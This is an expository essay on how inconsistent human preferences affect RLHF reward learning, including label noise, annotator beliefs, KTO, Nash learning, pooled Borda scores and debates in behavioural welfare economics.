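In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested procedure invariance with 500 comparisons of chatbot answers. Annotators scored answers from 1 to 7. Annotators also compared the same answers in pairs and could call them equal.

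| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie and the other a preference | 45.0% |
| The methods gave opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and pairwise choices disagree in about 60% of cases, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. A seven-point scale will often give two slightly different answers the same score, which is compatible with a single ranking. Opposite preferences are a more serious problem, and they make up about a third of the cases in which both methods gave a preference.

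Some of the disagreement between the two methods may also come from differences between annotators. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's pairwise choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between the two methods is 63.1%. Changing the method may therefore add little to the disagreement between annotators.

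The evidence is therefore weaker than for preference reversals between bets, where each person answered in both ways and most reversals went in the predicted direction. Bansal and colleagues have no comparable prediction. They suggest that people give denser answers higher scores but care more about accuracy when choosing. In one of their examples, though, annotators chose the denser answer but gave it a lower score.

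The method of judging also affected how the reward models compared. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared the selected answers with those of a reference model. When the judges chose between answers, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. The advantage of training on choices disappeared, but a difference of 0.7 points is too small to show that the order reversed.

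### Not noticing a swapped answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice blindness experiment from photographs to chatbot answers. Fifty people each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to explain their choice. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps.

One participant had chosen an answer explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

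Someone who doesn't report a swap may have had no real preference, may have forgotten which answer she preferred, or may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Wu looked in the explanations for evidence of which had happened.

| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 21% |
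| Only general remarks | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people described an answer that was no longer on the screen. They must have remembered something about it, and many may still have preferred it. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Only the 21% who gave reasons drawn from the swapped answer clearly resemble the man who praised the missing earrings. Language models sorted the explanations, with some manual checks, so these shares are approximate.

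Showing both answers again would be a better test. Someone with a stable preference would usually make the same choice even after forgetting the first one, while someone with no preference would pick either. Wu leaves this for future work. In the three-day retest, people repeated 68% of their choices, which suggests that many judgements reflect more than chance. But Wu also cites experiments with faces in which a swapped choice influenced people's later choices, so people may partly infer what they like from what they believe they chose.

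The 91% also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. Ordinary annotation software records the original click without swapping it, so an annotator who would miss a swap can still give a correct label. The finding matters more to developers who collect written reasons as well as choices.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much damage wrong labels would do, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. A short calculation shows what to expect. Let p be the probability that people prefer answer A, and let ε be the share of labels swapped at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

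p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as ε is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, so a reward model with unlimited data would still order every pair correctly. The differences between its scores would shrink, however. The table shows how much a true difference of 1 shrinks, along with Wu's results for the smaller of two reward models.

| Labels swapped | Difference of 1 becomes, in theory | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs whose order changed |
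|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy here is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators preferred. With the smaller model, the average difference in scores halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels. With the larger model, it halved at about 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this drop.

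Randomly swapping labels shrinks large reward differences more than small ones. With 10% of labels swapped, a difference of 1 keeps 78% of its size, while one of 2.9 keeps only about 62%. The best policy in RLHF depends on r/τ, so halving the penalty weight τ would make up for halving every reward, but not for uneven shrinkage. Wu's models also changed the order of many pairs, which no adjustment of τ can correct.

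Errors concentrated in close cases did more harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels where the answers were hardest to tell apart, 40% of test pairs changed order, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest 30%. This matters because people are least consistent about close cases. But people who can't decide would get only about half of those labels wrong, while Wu reversed all of them, so the experiment is closer to a systematic bias than to hesitation.

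Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers and used the model trained on unaltered labels to judge the choices. With half the labels swapped, the choices were no better than random, as expected, since such labels contain no information about what people preferred. The judging model is imperfect because its training labels include the original annotators' mistakes.

Developers can include errors in their models. If they know ε and it is the same for every pair, they can use the formula to recover p from p′. Richer models give each annotator or item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but argue that a missing preference and a preference that depends on wording need different treatment. With richer models, developers can answer the objection about random mistakes, including mistakes that vary between people,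 but they can't tell from the models which of two wordings elicits the true preference.

### Do cleaner data train better systems?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They applied each method to four public datasets, trained the same language model on the original and cleaned versions with DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. Only one method raised the average score on all four datasets. It scored the answers in each comparison with six existing reward models and removed the comparison if most of them gave the rejected answer the higher score.

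| Dataset | Original data | Disputed comparisons removed | Disputed labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the disputed labels instead of removing them lowered the score on three of the four datasets. If the labels had all been mistakes, reversing them should have helped, so the vote probably also picks out cases where the reward models are wrong or either answer is defensible.

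These results show that cleaning can improve a trained system by this measure, but a label counts as "clean" here when it matches the scores of other reward models. Removing human judgements that conflict with those scores could produce answers that another reward model scores highly but that people like no better. The separate comparison by GPT-4o, another language model, has the same limitation.

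Yeh and Li's comparison doesn't test whether removing judgements that people fail to repeat would help, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their own filtering would improve a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model on only the "much better" judgements, partly because people had repeated the slight ones less often. The model predicted 72.8% of these clearer preferences, but no version was trained on all the judgements, so we can't tell whether leaving out the slight ones helped. A direct test would train one system on all the judgements and another on only those that annotators repeat, then ask new people which system's answers they prefer, and ask them again a few days later.

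## Reward learning with other models of the person

Cleaning the data doesn't change the Bradley–Terry model, which still gives each answer one fixed score, shared by everyone, and assumes logistic error. Other researchers have changed the model by describing people's mistakes in more detail, giving up the single score, or letting scores differ between people. One group kept the model and trained people to answer as it predicts.

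### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled people who give in to temptation or are wrong about the world, dropping the assumption that people depart from their best plan only at random. They inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together.

They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts as

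reward / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. Unlike the discount factor γ, this rule can reverse the order of two rewards as both get closer. Take a woman with k = 1 who values a meal at a café at 10 and a doughnut at 4. The café is six steps from her home, and the direct route passes a doughnut shop after four. At home, the meal is worth 10/7, or 1.4, and the doughnut 4/5, or 0.8, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal only 10/3, or 3.3, so she buys the doughnut. If she had foreseen this, she could have taken an eight-step route that avoids the shop, since the meal would still have been worth 10/9, or 1.1.

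A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would treat her choice of the doughnut as evidence that she prefers doughnuts, and the longer route as a random mistake. A learner that models temptation would instead treat the longer route as evidence that she wants the meal and doesn't trust herself to walk past the shop.

Her choice is more informative if there is a second doughnut shop three steps from her home in the other direction. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone there, so buying one at the farther shop suggests temptation. But she may not have known about the nearer shop, in which case she may simply like doughnuts. The learner weighs these explanations by their prior probabilities, and her choice can't show whether those priors were right.

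When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain similar choices, those people also mentioned temptation and ignorance. The model therefore resembles the way people interpret each other, though this doesn't show that either interpretation is correct.

### What annotators think the machine can do

False beliefs can also affect how people compare examples of a machine's behaviour. The regret model assumes that an annotator judges each action against the best the machine could do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposed that she judges it by what she expects the machine to do next. Their model replaces the optimal policy with the policy she expects the machine to follow and keeps the rest of the regret model.

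For example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The short road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −90 if it falls, and the long road is worth 0. An annotator who imagines a perfect driver prefers the cliff road. But if the trained car falls 20% of the time, that road is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10. Training on her preference, which was right for a perfect car, therefore teaches this car to take the dangerous road.

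Dandekar and colleagues considered a simple case in which a person is wrong by δ about the value of one action and training follows her preferences exactly. They proved that the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) compared with the policy that ideal beliefs would have produced. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 leads to a loss of at most 10.

They then simulated a machine that crossed a grid with cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate. The simulated annotators assumed various rates of random moves when giving their preferences.

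| Machine's rate of random moves | Average return if annotators assume no random moves | Average return if they assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the machine helped when it was clumsy but did harm when it was fairly reliable. Telling annotators the truth about a machine may therefore not always produce the best training data.

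To test whether beliefs affect real people's choices, the researchers showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well, others a video of it crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the one who saw good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

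Participants who saw the crash also wrote less favourably about the car's skills, which fits the belief-based explanation. But a crash can make danger more salient without changing people's expectations of the car, and we would expect the same shift if preferences are constructed. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. To correct for beliefs, a learner would have to measure them separately, because a preference for the inland road could come from a low opinion of the car or a strong dislike of risk.

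### Prospect theory as a training objective

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used a formula from behavioural economics to train chatbots. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), uses people's ratings of single answers as good or bad, like those given with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, so people don't need to compare answers.

As in DPO, the reward comes from the log ratio ρ = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The reference point z is the average of ρ over the policy's own answers, or KL(π ‖ π_ref). Training maximises the average of

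w₊·σ(τ(ρ − z)) for answers marked good, and w₋·σ(τ(z − ρ)) for answers marked bad.

The weights w₊ and w₋ set how much each kind of answer counts, and τ controls how quickly the curve flattens. In the earlier DPO example with τ = 0.5, ρ is about 1.18 for answer A and −0.83 for answer B, which makes z about 0.47. If both weights are 1, A contributes 0.59 if someone marked it good, and B contributes 0.66 if someone marked it bad.

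The curve is S-shaped around a reference point, like the value function in prospect theory. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) therefore lists prospect theory as KTO's model of preference. In the original experiments, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, although it learned from less detailed feedback.

This success is weak evidence that prospect theory describes how annotators judge answers. Tversky and Kahneman measured how people value gains and losses of money. In KTO, the "gain" is a ratio of probabilities that the annotator never sees, and the reference point describes the chatbot's behaviour, not the annotator's expectations. The formula has no probability weighting, and by default it weights good and bad answers equally, so it has no loss aversion either.

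KTO may work well because it limits the effect of wrong labels, a reason that doesn't depend on prospect theory. In DPO, a judgement changes the policy in proportion to 1 − σ(u), where u is large when the policy already matches the judgement and very negative when it strongly contradicts it. In KTO, with a weight of 1, the change is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). At u = −4, the DPO figure is 0.98 and the KTO figure is 0.02, so KTO almost ignores labels that strongly contradict the policy. This is useful if those labels are careless clicks, but harmful if they are correct labels for answers that the policy has trouble learning.

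### Cycles instead of scores

In KTO, every answer still has a reward. Rémi Munos and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2023 with Nash learning from human feedback. They train a model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer, so its predictions can form a cycle. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy.

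In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that this is equivalent to an older voting rule if people who are indifferent choose at random. The rule selects a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the options that no other option or lottery would beat on average in majority votes.

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
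| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Let r, b and g be the probabilities of red, blue and green in the lottery. Against a rival that always answers red, the lottery wins the vote when it gives green and loses when it gives blue, so it wins at least as often as it loses only if g ≥ b. Doing the same against blue requires r ≥ g, and against green b ≥ r. All three conditions hold only if each colour has probability one third.

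The sizes of the majorities affect the lottery's probabilities. If 80% preferred red to blue, but only 60% preferred blue to green and 60% green to red, the maximal lottery would choose green 60% of the time and red and blue 20% each. Green gets the largest share because it beats red, which beats blue by a wide margin.

A Bradley–Terry model would give Ana, Bob and Carla's three colours equal scores, but in practice chance differences in the data break the tie, and training with a weak penalty magnifies those differences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,048 simulated comparisons with this pattern. Ordinary RLHF produced a model that almost always answered green, while a Nash-type method produced each colour about a third of the time.

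The cycle here comes from pooling three people who each have a transitive ranking, so it is not evidence against latent utility. If the system is told that the user is Ana, it should answer red every time. The same applies to the academic with three meeting places if the system is told the day. Only someone like Tversky's student, whose rule for comparing gambles produced a cycle, has no ranking for the system to find. A dataset in which each annotator judges one pair can't distinguish these cases, and Nash learning gives the same lottery in all of them.

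Avoiding a single score has other drawbacks. A chatbot that follows a maximal lottery may answer the same question differently each time, and finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. Some earlier algorithms guaranteed only that the average of all the policies during training would approach the equilibrium. Raheja and Pochhi describe a newer algorithm, EGPO, whose final policy approaches it.

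### What a pooled score averages

Most developers still fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's judgements. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when annotators differ in ways the data don't record, and every pair is equally common in the data, the model's scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the others. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved a more exact result, that the fitted model reproduces each answer's average win rate, apart from a correction for the usual penalty on large scores. It doesn't necessarily reproduce the result for each pair.

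Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the consequences with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two. The pooled model therefore gives red the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, blue gets the highest score. When the researchers trained language models on simulated data of this kind, RLHF switched from blue to red after they added green, while the Nash-type method chose blue both times.

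Nobody in this group violates menu independence, but the pooled score does. A developer who saw the switch could easily mistake it for a decoy effect in how individuals choose.

Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. If those two can't stand blue, red may be the better compromise. Neither the majority vote nor the Borda count measures how strongly anyone feels.

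The Borda count also depends on how many similar answers the dataset contains. Suppose we add three shades of blue that people can't tell apart from the first, so they choose among the four blues at random. Red now wins 13 of its 25 comparisons and each blue wins an average of 13.5, so blue moves ahead although nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a test with answers and judgements from language models, near-duplicates changed their method's reward function much less than the standard one. Maximal lotteries are also robust to such duplicates.

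A pooled score also can't always recover the average of people's rewards. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can always recover this average from anonymous comparisons, even when there are only two annotators and two answers and the data is unlimited.

| First annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses A | Average difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.7 |
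| 99.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |

As the first annotator's figure approaches 100%, the average grows without limit, but the data stay the same. With more annotators, even the sign can be wrong. If two thirds choose A 80% of the time and one third choose it 0.1% of the time, A wins 53% of comparisons, but the average reward difference is about −1.4, in favour of B. Averaging also assumes that one person's units of reward are comparable with another's.

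### Learning a distribution, or a score for each person

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree or that the data is missing something relevant, so a developer can act cautiously. For example, if half of annotators would score a blunt reply at 4 and the other half at −1, its average is 1.5. If everyone would score a polite reply at 1, a system that avoids bad results for anyone would choose the polite reply despite its lower average.

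They applied this to a dataset in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model merges the two standards, so it can give a harmful answer a high score because it is helpful. Penalising answers with a wide spread of scores made the model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

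However, comparisons of two answers contain limited information about such differences. If half of a group ranks red first, blue second and green third, and the other half ranks them in the opposite order, every pair of colours splits the group evenly. The same would happen in a group where all six possible rankings were equally common. Rankings of all three colours would distinguish the two groups, because nobody in the first puts blue at the top. Raheja and Pochhi report a general proof that anonymous comparisons of two answers can't identify the types of annotator in a population, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

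Another solution is to record who made each judgement. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues trained a reward model that uses a few of a person's comparisons to estimate what kind of user she is and predict her other preferences. This drops the assumption that everyone shares the same scores, but keeps a fixed reward function for each person. The method needs several judgements from every user, and if a user was careless or influenced by the wording, it will treat the effect as her personal taste.

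### Circumstances that change what matters

A person can also want different behaviour in different circumstances without any change in her priorities. Someone may not mind a robot arm passing over a cold stove, but want it to keep well away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, drop the assumption that a feature such as distance from the stove counts equally in every situation. They write the reward as

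R(s) = θ₁·φ′₁(s) + θ₂·φ′₂(s) + …,

where the weights θ represent the person's lasting priorities, and each φ′ adjusts a feature to the circumstances.

For example, let distance d and heat h run from 0 to 1, and let the adjusted feature be 1 − h(1 − d). When the stove is off, the feature equals 1 at any distance, so distance doesn't matter. At full heat, it equals d. Suppose the person gives this feature a weight of 10, and that going round the stove increases d from 0.2 to 0.8 but takes three extra steps, each of which reduces the reward by 1. At full heat, the longer route gains 10 × 0.6, or 6, which outweighs the 3 lost to the extra steps. At a heat of 0.3, the same weight of 10 gives a gain of only 1.8, so the robot should take the short route.

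The researchers learn the adjustments separately from the priorities. They show a person two situations and ask her in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. She can also answer that there is no difference. They then use ordinary comparisons to learn how much she cares about each feature.

In simulations with a robot arm, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as rival methods to reach the same accuracy, after equal numbers of preparatory questions. With five to ten ordinary comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. But the simulated people had rewards of exactly the form the method assumes, which favoured it. The method also sometimes failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off.

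Twelve real people then taught a robot how to carry utensils of varying sharpness near a person. They rated the adjusted features as closer to what they wanted than the unadjusted one, and there was little further improvement after 50 questions. Six wanted broadly the same adjustment for distance from the person, while the other six described five different ones. Users also had to understand each feature and know which ones depended on circumstances.

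This kind of dependence on context is compatible with latent utility, because the stove's heat belongs in the description of the option. But the same formula could describe a preference reversal in which asking for a price increases the weight of the dollar prize. Most of us think the heat should matter and the form of the question shouldn't, but a learner can't get that judgement from the formula.

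### Training people to fit the model

All these methods make the model more like people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers more like the model's predictions. Participants learned the rewards in a delivery game and then compared clips of a vehicle's moves. The researchers wanted some participants to judge the clips by partial return and others by regret.

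They did this in three experiments. In the first, they showed each clip with its partial return or regret, but didn't tell people to use that number. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and corrected their practice answers. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage judgements by regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

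The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the intended rule, compared with a control group.

| Intervention | Partial return: control → intervention | Regret: control → intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

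The six increases are statistically significant, but the two small decreases are not. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had nine or ten, so their figures are rough. The control groups already agreed with regret more often than with partial return, which left less room for improvement. People who learned to calculate regret also found it harder to concentrate on the second game.

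Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider where the vehicle ended up. People's answers shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, rather than towards the rule the researchers had in mind.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe these interventions as changing how people express their preferences but not their reward functions. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same rewards and the researchers could check what a learner recovered from their answers. Displaying the numbers and training people in regret both usually led to better learned behaviour. However, a close fit between the answers and the model doesn't guarantee a better reward function. Training people in partial return made their answers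 fit the model much better, but the vehicle that learned from those answers in the same game drove worse than one that learned from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

The training also changed the question that people answered. After learning about partial return, participants no longer said which path they preferred, but which had the highest score so far, a question with a correct answer they could calculate. When researchers later asked how often they agreed that the higher score meant the better path, their average rating was 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for the group trained in regret. Many people in the first group were apparently applying a rule they only partly accepted.

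That may be harmless if the rule makes the answers measure one well-defined quantity and the learning algorithm treats them as measurements of that quantity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that answers given under different rules could complement each other. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing when judged by partial return, while buying the ticket was a poor decision when judged by regret. But calculating either score requires a reward function that someone has already specified. Outside the game, an annotator who follows a developer's rule for what counts as a good answer may be supplying the developer's preferences.

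Dandekar and colleagues face a similar question because they recommend showing annotators clips of the machine's current behaviour. They consider this honest if the clips are representative, and manipulative if the developer selects them to obtain particular answers. This standard works for beliefs about a machine, which can be true or false. It is harder to apply when training annotators how to compare two answers, because there may be no fact for the training to represent accurately.

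A developer could test whether such training changes people's preferences by randomly assigning annotators to one of two rules and fitting each group's answers with the model that matches its rule. If both groups' answers lead to the same reward function, the training probably changed only how people report what they want. If the reward functions differ by more than chance and fitting errors can explain, the training has changed the preferences of at least one group. The delivery game can't show whether training changes the preferences people bring with them, because the researchers supplied the rewards.

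## Which preference should count when choices conflict

If wording, practice or training changes what people prefer, a developer has to decide which version of the preference a system should satisfy. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of those sums. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

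### Recovering the choice without the error

Many behavioural economists would look for the value the students would have given if they had made no mistake. Hausman calls this approach preference purification. When someone's choices conflict, an economist treats at least one as a mistake, works out what the person would have chosen without it, and judges the person's welfare by that choice.

Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein illustrate the approach with a cafeteria where customers buy more of whatever food is displayed prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Sunstein and Thaler want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". By this they mean judged by the choices customers would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

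Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned this idea into a calculation in 2001. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about hypothetical treatments are inconsistent with expected utility. The doctor fits prospect theory to those answers, then replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities and sets λ, the extra weight on losses, to 1, leaving the curve for the value of outcomes unchanged.

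This correction lowers the value of a 5% chance of $100, for the woman who values it at $10, to 0.05^(1/0.88) × 100, or about $3.30. A system that used the correction would not buy her the ticket for $8, but it would accept the even chance of winning $180 or losing $100 that she refuses.

Purification is most convincing when something outside the person's mind determines the right answer. For example, energy companies sometimes sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that we can reasonably call this a mistake. But no comparable external standard determines how much a mug should be worth to someone.

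### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as if a perfectly rational agent lived inside her, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, though they don't claim that economists literally believe this. They object that purification requires everyone to have a capacity for error-free reasoning that would produce a consistent ranking, and that there is no psychological evidence of such a capacity. Psychologists can use the effect of attention on choice to explain why customers choose the cake at the front, and calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to that explanation.

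They also question whether better reasoning would remove the inconsistency. In their example, Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display. A SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how much health should count against pleasure. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination towards whatever is at the front. His choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do, so there is no single purified preference to recover.

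Infante and colleagues object to the doctor's calculation, arguing that people who have just read that a chance is 1% believe it is 1%, even though they choose as if it were something else. Oprea's experiment with riskless boxes of money suggests that some of this distortion is error, but Bleichrodt and colleagues' method treats all of it as error.

Hausman replied that we can identify some purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can conclude that fruit would suit him better than cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets eating the cake when he looks in a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret not having brought enough money to buy it. Asking Joe which mood represents his true self may not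 settle the matter, because his answer might also depend on his mood.

A defender of purification could instead define purified preferences as the ones a person would have if all her preferences were consistent, whatever process produced them. This avoids the psychological objection. But the woman with the bets could become consistent either by choosing B or by lowering her price for B to less than $4. Each requires one change, so we can't use consistency to choose between them.

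Infante and colleagues accept a more modest version of the doctor's calculation, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment may have to assign one address to a job seeker who has two, without claiming that it is the real home. A doctor could likewise adjust the patient's answers to fit a usable model, without claiming that the result was in the patient's mind all along. Lambert and colleagues are similarly modest in treating a reward model as a target for training.

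### Keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that does not require a hidden ranking. Roughly, X is unambiguously chosen over Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available, however the options are worded or displayed. Under weak assumptions, this relation has no cycles. It also ranks as many pairs of options as possible without ever contradicting a choice.

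Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. The rule ranks the mug above any sum under $3.12 and below any sum over $7.12. It does not rank the mug against sums between those amounts.

Suppose the woman's prices serve only to decide which bet she plays, as in Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's 1990 experiment. Both bets are available each time, but she gets A when she chooses directly and B when she prices A at $4 and B at $5. Neither bet is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the rule gives a system no reason to pick either one for her.

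Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude choices that people made when they could not properly pay attention, process the information or carry out their intentions. A counts as preferred if we exclude the prices, and B does if we exclude the direct choice. Evidence that people overprice long shots supports excluding the prices. But people also give too much weight to the most important feature when they choose directly, at least compared with other methods of eliciting preferences, so it isn't clear that the prices are what we should exclude.

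Collecting more data of this kind can't fill the gaps, because each new wording or method can only remove rankings that held before. The rule also treats any mistake a person makes every time as a preference. If the woman always pays $8 for the lottery ticket because she overestimates her chances, none of her choices will contradict that valuation. Correcting the mistake would again require a judgement about which choices to exclude.

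### Valuing opportunity instead

In 2004, Sugden proposed an opportunity criterion, by which people's opportunities to choose are valuable whether or not their choices are consistent. Applying it does not require working out what people prefer. A cafeteria that offers cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that offers only fruit, even if his choice depends on the display.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies two principles that separate the approaches. The first is that what counts as good for a person should not depend on context. The second, consumer sovereignty, is that consumers' own choices have authority. Infante and colleagues defend respect for choices by treating citizens as employers and public officials as their agents. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices.

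*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach has limitations of its own. One difficulty is that many pairs of menus can't be ranked by size, because each contains something the other lacks. A system that acts for people can let the woman choose between the bets, but if she asks it to choose for her, the criterion gives it little guidance. A chatbot can offer several answers or make its settings easy to change, but it still has to decide which few of millions of possible answers to offer.

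### Asking people to reconsider

We could show people where their choices conflict and let them decide which were mistakes, instead of deciding for them. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with his own choices. Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between a certain $500,000 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain sum. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000, and together these preferences violate the independence axiom, which he defended.

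Savage then imagined each problem as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that only eleven of them mattered. He decided that he would not give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, so he reversed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had merely answered a third question and trusted that answer most. If he had started from the thought that 10% and 11% are nearly the same, he might have reversed his first choice instead.

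In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested how people resolve conflicts between their choices and the axioms they want to follow. They first explained six axioms, including transitivity, independence and menu independence, using coloured circles. Participants could select an axiom to make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves, and this decision could affect their payment. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to produce violations of the axioms. Afterwards, they saw where their choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, and could change the choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave the conflict unresolved.

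Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", to check whether participants were just agreeing with the experimenters. Participants selected the reversed rules only about 10% of the time. But participants who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not.

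When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. They left just over a third of the conflicts unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the lottery choices that participants changed as mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they caution against generalising.

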